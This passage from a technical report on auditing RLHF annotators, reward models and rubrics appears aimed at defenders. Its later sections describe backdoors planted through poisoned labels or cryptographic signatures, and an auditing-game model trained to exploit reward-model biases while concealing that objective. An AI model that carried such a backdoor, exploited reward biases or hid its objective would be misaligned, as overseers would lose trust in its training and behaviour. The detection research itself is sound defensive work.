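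| Misreads the instructions | Takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer meant "informative" | Clarify the instructions and collect the labels again |
| Dissents | Understands the instructions but has different values from most people | Keep the labels |
| Attacks | Prefers the harmful answer on safety questions, which make up 30% of the data | Remove all the labels, including those that look fine |

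A filter based on disagreement rate would treat all four alike. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) adds another cause of disagreement, ambiguous text, which has nothing to do with the annotator.

### Bad work at large data suppliers

One person can belong to more than one of these groups. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) reported that a contractor who had worked for several AI companies told the news site 404 Media that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. The contractor wasn't sure how much difference this made, since hundreds of other people were also rating.

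The article is mostly about contractors on OpenAI projects who lost their jobs for having AI do their work. Some of these projects have more than ten thousand contractors. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. An internal document forbids reviewers from using AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. Mercor, which hires some of the contractors, says it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task.

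Labels copied from a language model can be harder to spot than random ones, because they may be sensible and consistent. If many contractors use the same model, their labels will share its biases and agree with one another, which makes the contractors look reliable.

Scale AI, a data supplier in which Meta bought a 49% stake, reportedly had a much larger problem. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation into a programme meant to have experts help train Google's AI. Internal documents describe contributors submitting gibberish, false information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024. A former manager said Scale once put 800 spammers into their team. Scale disputes the story and says it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers. The article doesn't estimate how much got through.

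Some of Scale's memos called for rejecting or removing contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. Such a rule removes honest workers along with spammers, as well as any views that are more common in those countries.

### What repeated questions reveal

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated questions in two existing datasets to measure how often annotators contradict themselves. In PRISM, people rate chatbots' answers. In PluriHarms, 100 people each rate how harmful 150 prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100.

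The same annotator gave two very similar items scores at least 15 points apart in 19.9% of pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of pairs in PluriHarms. The paper's appendix uses a wider pool of pairs and puts the PRISM figure at about 55%. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

Annotators can be inconsistent without being careless. Of 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, the researchers classed 25 as content, such as greetings, that nobody could plausibly have a real preference about. In another 14, there was more than one reasonable way to judge the answer. For example, the annotator might have found a neutral reply about a celebrity balanced one day and evasive the next.

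To study the effect on harm ratings, they used a second measure. For annotator $a$ and a theme $t$, such as self-harm or privacy, it is

$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a\text{'s ratings within } t)}{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\text{equally many of } a\text{'s ratings, drawn at random})\big]}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across themes. Annotators' inconsistency had a correlation of −0.65 with their average harm rating, so less consistent annotators tended to be more permissive. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

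This measure can penalize careful work. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary within a theme. Suppose five prompts about self-harm deserve 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. An annotator who gives those scores will have a ratio of about 1 if their other ratings vary as much. An annotator who reacts only to the topic and gives all five a 90 will have a ratio of zero and a higher average. Such annotators may account for part of the −0.65.

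Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering annotators reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points, but both figures seem too high. They simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from only the more consistent half reversed the majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and panels drawn from only the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. The 13.2 points are the gap between the halves' average ratings, so removing one half would shift the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

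The filter flips 11% of verdicts, which is still a large effect for what looks like routine cleaning. It makes the ratings stricter, but not clearly better. The researchers call it an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators this way improves a reward model.

They also found that demographic, political and psychological traits hardly predicted inconsistency, so a developer can't screen for it when hiring. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person.

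### Why a steady annotator passes

Repeating questions shows only whether an annotator answers consistently. It won't catch someone who misreads "helpful" the same way every time, or someone who always prefers the more dangerous answer.

To find where annotators interpret a term differently, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing them or looking for items that divide groups in unexpected ways. For example, a grieving user might ask how to cancel a dead parent's phone contract. One answer lists the steps, and the other mostly offers sympathy. If two groups of annotators split on pairs like this but agree on almost everything else, they probably understand "helpful" differently.

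But the same split would appear if one group understood the instructions and believed that comfort should come first. A developer can't tell a misreading from a dissenting view by the labels alone, but could state the intended meaning and collect the labels again. Annotators who had misread the instructions should then change their answers, while dissenters might object or keep theirs, though an attacker could imitate either group.

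### Paying for care without a true label

Annotators who are paid the same for a guess as for a careful judgment can earn more per hour by guessing. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, studied how a company could check how careful annotators are and pay them for being careful. In their model, an annotator judges each comparison carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. The company wants to estimate $\eta$, but it can't do this by marking labels right or wrong, because two careful people may prefer different answers.

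The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs. If a careful annotator prefers the first answer with probability $p$ and the expert does with probability $p_e$, the two agree at the rate

$$\frac12 + \frac{\bar c\,\eta}{2}, \qquad \bar c = \mathbb{E}\big[4(p-\tfrac12)(p_e-\tfrac12)\big].$$

Suppose both probabilities are 0.7 for every pair, which makes the pairs fairly close calls. A fully careful annotator then agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs agrees 56.4% of the time. The company would need about 10,000 expert checks to tell them apart with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

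The alternative is to give annotators some pairs twice. If a careful annotator changes their mind with probability $\delta/2$, the two labels match at the rate

$$\frac12 + \frac{(1-\delta)\,\eta}{2}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, the careful annotator matches their own earlier label 95% of the time, and the one who guesses on a fifth of pairs matches theirs 86% of the time. Just over 100 repeats are enough to tell the two apart. The advantage comes from comparing annotators with themselves instead of with an expert, which removes differences of opinion.

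The researchers also calculated the minimum number of labels that experts would have to check in four real datasets. On three of them, even the best possible test would need 100 to 500 checked labels per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons were clear. If each annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that could afford that many expert checks might as well have the experts do the labelling, although their labels would need checking too.

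Expert checks are also unfair to dissenters. If an annotator prefers the first answer with probability 0.2 and the expert prefers it with probability 0.8, $\bar c$ is −0.36. The annotator would agree with the expert 32% of the time when answering carefully and 50% of the time when flipping a coin, so taking more care lowers their score.

Liu and colleagues then compared two ways to pay. One is a fixed bonus for annotators whose labels match on enough of the repeated pairs. The other is linear pay, which rises steadily with the share that match. Neither is as good for the company as seeing $\eta$ directly, partly because a careful annotator can lose money through bad luck and wants compensation for that risk. The researchers prove that the company's loss, compared with this ideal, shrinks in proportion to

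$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}\,n\log n}}\ \text{ with a bonus,}\qquad \frac{1}{\mathcal{I}\,n}\ \text{ with linear pay.}$$

Here $n$ is the number of checked labels and $\mathcal{I}$, the Fisher information, measures how much each check reveals about $\eta$. No other contract can improve on the rate for linear pay. Going from 100 to 10,000 checks would cut the loss by a factor of about 14 with a bonus and 100 with linear pay. These rates describe large $n$, so they don't show which scheme is better with only 20 repeats.

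The model doesn't account for an annotator who is careful but harmful. Someone who always chose the unsafe answer would give the same label each time a pair was shown and earn the full bonus. So would someone who saved effort by always choosing the longer answer. Someone who always clicks the first answer is easier to catch, because the developer can swap the order when showing the pair again.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) considers annotators who misreport their preferences to pull the model toward what they want. A training method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by doing this. Such a method would discourage exaggeration, but an annotator who sincerely prefers harmful answers would still report that preference. The analysis also assumes that the annotators represent the population whose preferences the model should follow, which an organized group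 of attackers would not.

### Filters that remove dissenters

Since steady annotators pass a consistency check, a developer may want to compare them with one another and remove those who agree least. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three such filters on two datasets whose creators had already identified spammers. One contains safety ratings by 123 people, 19 of them spammers, and the other is a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of them spammers.

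The filters often removed honest annotators who disagreed with the others and left spammers in. On the safety ratings, two of the three filters did better than removing nobody, but only when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators. On the survey, none did better, however many annotators they removed. The researchers recommend removing less than 5%, which is well below the share of spammers in either dataset.

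Most spammers' answers looked like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer over and over. If the majority calls 80% of items safe, someone who always clicks "safe" agrees with it 80% of the time. A careful dissenter who differs on 30% of items agrees only 70% of the time, so a filter based on agreement removes the dissenter first. The spammer labels came from earlier quality checks and may contain mistakes, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on them. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding other evidence, such as the time spent on each item and test questions with known answers.

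Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) designed NUTMEG to keep dissent while removing noise. Dawid and Skene's method assumes one true label for each item, whereas NUTMEG allows one for each group of annotators and estimates how often each person departs from their own group's answer. In simulations with an 80% majority and a 20% minority, its estimates of annotators' reliability correlated with the truth at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which also assumes a single true label. The simulated annotators behaved much as the model assumes, so real data would probably be harder.

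NUTMEG could also protect attackers. The developer has to assign each annotator to a group, and Ivey and colleagues mention that annotators' behaviour could determine the groups when background information is missing. If twenty accounts all prefer unsafe answers, grouping by behaviour would put them together, and NUTMEG would record the unsafe answer as correct for that group.

### Disagreement and its limits

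*Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes how researchers have moved from trying to eliminate disagreement between annotators to treating it as information. Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to make AI reflect a range of human values, argue that averaging hides real differences between groups. PluriHarms partly supports this view. Annotators with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated, male or liberal annotators tended to give lower ones. Models also predicted ratings better when the researchers adapted them to individual annotators.

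However, annotators' traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% with interactions between traits, while the features of the prompts explained 27%. Traits could not have explained much, because most of the variation is between prompts, but these figures are also consistent with a lot of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found noise in the same 15,000 ratings, so the dataset contains both real disagreement and answers that mean little.

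Calling any annotator or rubric harmful requires a standard that doesn't change with the annotators, and this limits the case for keeping disagreement. Without such a standard, a person who prefers dangerous medicine doses would just hold a minority view, and a rubric that ignores safety would just be another perspective. Even in PluriHarms, Li and colleagues fixed two points on the scale. They told participants that a question about the weather in Seattle scores 0 and one about how to traffic children scores 100, then asked them to rate everything else by their own values.

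A developer can do something similar by fixing the answers to a small set of test questions and letting annotators differ on the rest. Choosing that set is a value judgment, so the developer should be open about it. An attacker who recognizes the test questions will answer them correctly, which is a reason to mix them in with ordinary work and include narrow topics such as drug doses.

The developer can also cap each annotator's share of the labels on any one topic. This limits the damage from a lone attacker while keeping a dissenter's view in the data, and the developer doesn't need to know which of the two an annotator is.

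## Inspecting rubrics and trained evaluators directly

A developer can also examine the rubric or the finished evaluator without asking who is at fault. This may be the only option when someone else trained the evaluator and published it without its data. The simplest check is to run the evaluator on cases with trusted labels and count its mistakes.

### How many cases a test needs

If a fault affects a share $q$ of inputs, the probability that $n$ random cases include none of them is

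$$(1-q)^n.$$

If a fault affects 2% of inputs, the probability that a random sample includes no affected input is 0.13 with 100 cases and 0.002 with 300. For a 95% chance of including at least one, a developer needs about $3/q$ cases, where $q$ is the fraction of inputs affected, or about 150 for this fault.

A test that includes affected inputs can still miss the fault, because sound evaluators make mistakes too. Suppose a sound evaluator gets 10% of trusted cases wrong, and a faulty one also gets every affected input wrong. If 2% of cases are affected, the faulty evaluator's error rate is 11.8%. Distinguishing the two rates, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 3,200 cases. If the developer suspects a particular topic, 20 cases on that topic are plenty, since a sound evaluator would get about two wrong and an evaluator with that fault would get all 20 wrong.

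Random sampling is unlikely to find a rare trigger. If a phrase appears in one of every million ordinary inputs, the developer needs to sample about three million inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. An attacker can also choose a phrase that ordinary users never write.

### Pairs that differ in one feature

When a developer suspects that a feature sways the evaluator, a much more sensitive test is to compare pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. An evaluator that ignores the feature should choose each version about half the time. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a preference as strong as the reward model's for "AI" in the alignment-tampering experiment would be obvious.

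The test doesn't require a separate reward model. Hahm and colleagues also applied it to a policy trained with DPO, scoring each answer by how much training had changed its probability. The answer with "AI" scored higher in 74.4% of pairs.

Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate a feature, then rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration. Because the model had rewritten both versions, its side effects should largely cancel. The researchers tested four reward models and three LLM judges on length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and asked three people to judge each of 100 pairs per feature.

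The human judgments matter because an evaluator's strong preference may be reasonable. Evaluators chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

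The labels behind such a bias can look almost balanced. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Retraining on pairs that marked the exaggerated answer as worse only reduced the average rate of disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five high-quality reward models and still found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence, along with biases related to particular models' styles and answer order. A simple linear correction inside the model reduced some of the biases but not others.

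### Looking for a bias nobody suspected

A language model can supply the hypothesis that a paired test needs. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model propose biases and repeatedly refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured answers with redundant spacing or invented content.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to describe what a reward model rewards. A description passed if adding the behaviour it described to the lower-scoring answer raised that answer's score, and removing the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer lowered that answer's score. Depending on the models involved, 38% to 48% of descriptions passed, compared with 19% to 23% for an older method that used a fixed list of attributes. About a quarter would pass if the edits moved scores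 up or down at random.

The same descriptions correctly predicted the reward model's preferred answer 82% to 92% of the time. A description can therefore predict preferences well without describing their cause, and a developer who skipped the edits would trust too many descriptions.

Using 50 answer pairs, He and colleagues identified six suspected faults in the reward model RM-Mistral-7B. They include padding, repeating the user's own details, and assertive wording such as "you should expect" in place of "you can expect". Another, adding a range of uncertainty, could improve many answers. Retraining against the suspected faults raised the model's score on a reward-hacking benchmark from 70.2% to 78.7%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain did not depend on identifying the faults. Identifying them helped more on a second benchmark, for judging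 biases, where the score rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% using ordinary data.

Open-ended searches also raise false alarms. In the audits that *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes, an automated auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy in about a quarter of sessions, though nobody had planted one. At that rate, ten independent sessions would have about a 94% chance of producing at least one such false alarm. Recurrence makes a finding more credible but doesn't confirm it, since this false alarm also recurred, so a suspected bias still needs a paired test.

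*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams of human auditors investigated a model trained to exploit reward models' biases and conceal this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026). The model had learned 52 false beliefs about reward models, such as that they rate recipes higher for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared the model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning, and the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language mentioned in another of the false beliefs. This approach requires a copy of the model from before the suspect training, which is a good reason to keep one.

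### Describing what a dataset rewards

A developer who has the preference data can look for biases in it before training anything. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) compresses a dataset into a short list of written principles from which a language model can reconstruct the labels as well as possible.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, use a sparse autoencoder instead. This is a small neural network that re-expresses a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few active features from a larger set, where each feature ideally corresponds to one recognizable idea. The method has three steps:

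1. Turn both answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtract one list from the other, and train the autoencoder on the differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
2. Have a language model describe each feature from five example pairs, and keep the description only if it also fits other pairs.
3. Estimate how each feature affects the raters' choices.

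For the last step, let $z_j$ be the strength of feature $j$ in answer A relative to answer B, and $\ell$ the difference in length. The model is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell),$$

so $\beta_j$ measures the feature's effect after allowing for length.

Movva and colleagues applied this to seven datasets and found a harmful preference in LMArena, where members of the public vote on chatbots' answers. Refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in the dataset. In the comparisons where the refusal feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request, the other often contained unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the win rate by 14 points.

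They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest values of this feature and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy on other qualities did not change significantly. The same relabelling moved 16 of 30 models in LMArena's chatbot ranking by at least 50 rating points.

Describing what raters chose doesn't explain why. In another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. The annotators' choices were sensible, but a reward model trained on them could still learn to penalize sustainability where it is relevant.

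The method would probably miss the rater who reverses labels on medicine doses. It uses only thirty-two features, so it is unlikely to have one for a rare topic. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because the numerical representations they used are unlikely to capture correctness.

A variant of the method could help find raters who have a broader bias. Movva and colleagues let $\beta_j$ differ between annotators and estimated that 18% of them preferred paragraphs to lists, against the general trend. They wanted to personalize answers, but a developer could fit the same model to a safety feature and look for annotators whose preference is the opposite of most others'.

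### A reward model with readable parts

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the autoencoder into the reward model itself. Their model, SARM, reads an answer with the first half of a language model's layers, converts the result into features, and computes the score as

$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i,$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, so a developer can trace each score to a limited number of them. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature after reading passages that activate it. A feature for harmful advice had a negative weight, as one would hope, and a feature for ethical considerations had a positive one.

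A developer can also change a weight by hand. When Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe answers to safety questions rose and other scores hardly changed. The readable design did not reduce accuracy, and the version with about four billion parameters scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) needs less compute because it leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small scoring layer on selected features.

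The descriptions may be misleading. One of the passages that activated SARM's "ethical considerations" feature was the stock closing line "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A positive weight on that feature may therefore partly reward polite closings, the kind of habit that CHERRL's policy learned to exploit. SARM's training also adjusts the layers that feed the autoencoder, so a backdoor's trigger phrase could come to activate a feature whose description sounds desirable. Inspecting the weights and descriptions would not reveal the backdoor unless someone happened to test the phrase.

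*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to produce a written rubric that imitates an existing reward model. The rubric may be easier to read than thousands of weights, but it can be easy to read and still be harmful.

A reward model's bias may come from the language model it was built on rather than from its labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten leading open reward models and found that their values differed depending on which language model each started from. Before blaming the raters, a developer should check whether the bias also appears in the preference data.

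### Auditing a rubric with PReMISE

Reading a rubric is a poor test of the scores it produces, so *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) tests a rubric together with the judge that uses it. The system can also derive a rubric from preference data. For each pair of answers, a language model lists 5 to 15 criteria on which they differ, and the system then merges criteria that measure the same thing. On UltraFeedback, it reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711, kept the 40 with the most support and selected 20 varied ones from those.

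The audit covers four qualities:

- Structure: whether each criterion measures one behaviour, is free of contradictions, has clear limits, and is concrete enough for a judge to apply to the text in front of it.
- Reliability: whether different judges agree, whether one judge agrees with itself on a second run, and whether rewording the rubric changes the scores.
- Preference fit: whether the criteria apply to typical prompts and help the judge predict people's choices.
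- Robustness: how often an answer can score well while violating a criterion's purpose.

In the robustness test, one language model writes answers designed to exploit a criterion, the judge scores them, and a third model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each high-scoring answer is a real exploit. The fool rate is the share of attempts that score at least 7 out of 10 and that the third model identifies as real exploits.

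Roy and colleagues compared their rubrics with those from five other methods on four preference datasets. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, and accuracy is the share of human preferences that judges predicted correctly.

| Source of the rubric | Agreement | Fool rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentEval | 0.58 | 33.0% | 68.2% |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 0.56 | 51.7% | 67.5% |
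| AutoRule | 0.51 | 50.2% | 68.2% |
| CritiQ | 0.36 | 43.9% | 68.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 0.32 | 29.7% | 68.7% |
| PReMISE, as derived | 0.53 | 46.4% | 65.0% |
| PReMISE, selected to fit preferences | 0.50 | 43.2% | 68.6% |
| PReMISE, edited to resist exploits | 0.52 | 36.0% | 64.9% |

No method was best at everything, and agreement between judges was a poor predictor of robustness. Judges agreed least about Auto-Rubric's criteria, which were the hardest to exploit. But Roy and colleagues found that on UltraFeedback, fewer than one of Auto-Rubric's 20 criteria applied to a typical prompt, so its high accuracy may come more from the judge than from the rubric.

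The last two rows show PReMISE's two repairs. The first drops criteria on which the human-preferred answer too rarely scores higher. The second rewrites criteria to close loopholes, for example by capping the score when a certain fault is present. The first repair raised accuracy and the second lowered the fool rate, but each did little for the other measure. The fool rates are approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits that the checking model reported.

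An audit like this can miss a harmful rubric. The robustness test looks for answers that violate a criterion's purpose, so it may find nothing to exploit in a criterion that openly rewards the wrong thing. Selecting criteria to fit preferences could also do harm. On LMArena's votes, it would probably drop a criterion that rewards refusing dangerous requests, since the preferred answer would usually score lower on it. Roy and colleagues say PReMISE is not meant for safety rules that should override preferences.

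### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who controls the whole training process can defeat testing even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this using digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored model gives the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input that exposes the backdoor.

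This proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can forge signatures, and that the tester can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Someone who could read the model's code and weights might notice the signature check. A separate result covers testers who can see the weights and even the training data, but only for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker can then follow the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tamper only with the random numbers. That result does not cover the large neural networks used as reward models and LLM judges.

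An annotator who controls some of the labels can't choose the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this makes an important difference. Suppose that a secret rule $V$ decides which inputs trigger the backdoor, and that the attacker installs it using only a set $S$ of labelled examples. Training on $S$ produces a model that fires on the right inputs. Write $B(M,x)$ for whether the backdoor in model $M$ fires on input $x$. Then

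$$h_S(x) = B(\mathrm{Train}(S),\,x)$$

is itself a good approximation of $V$. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can repeat the training and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's own training can't install it either. The argument also covers poisoned comparisons that reach a policy through a reward model.

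Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's and defender's success rates rose together. Both stayed at chance when learning the rule was as hard as a standard cryptographic problem.

This helps a defender only if they already have representative inputs that they know trigger the backdoor. Kaneko stresses that recovering the rule from examples is a different problem from discovering that a backdoor exists. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who can write text tailored to their secret rule. If an attacker changes only the labels on 0.5% of 100,000 comparisons, a developer who keeps the training data has all 500 poisoned examples but doesn't know which they are.
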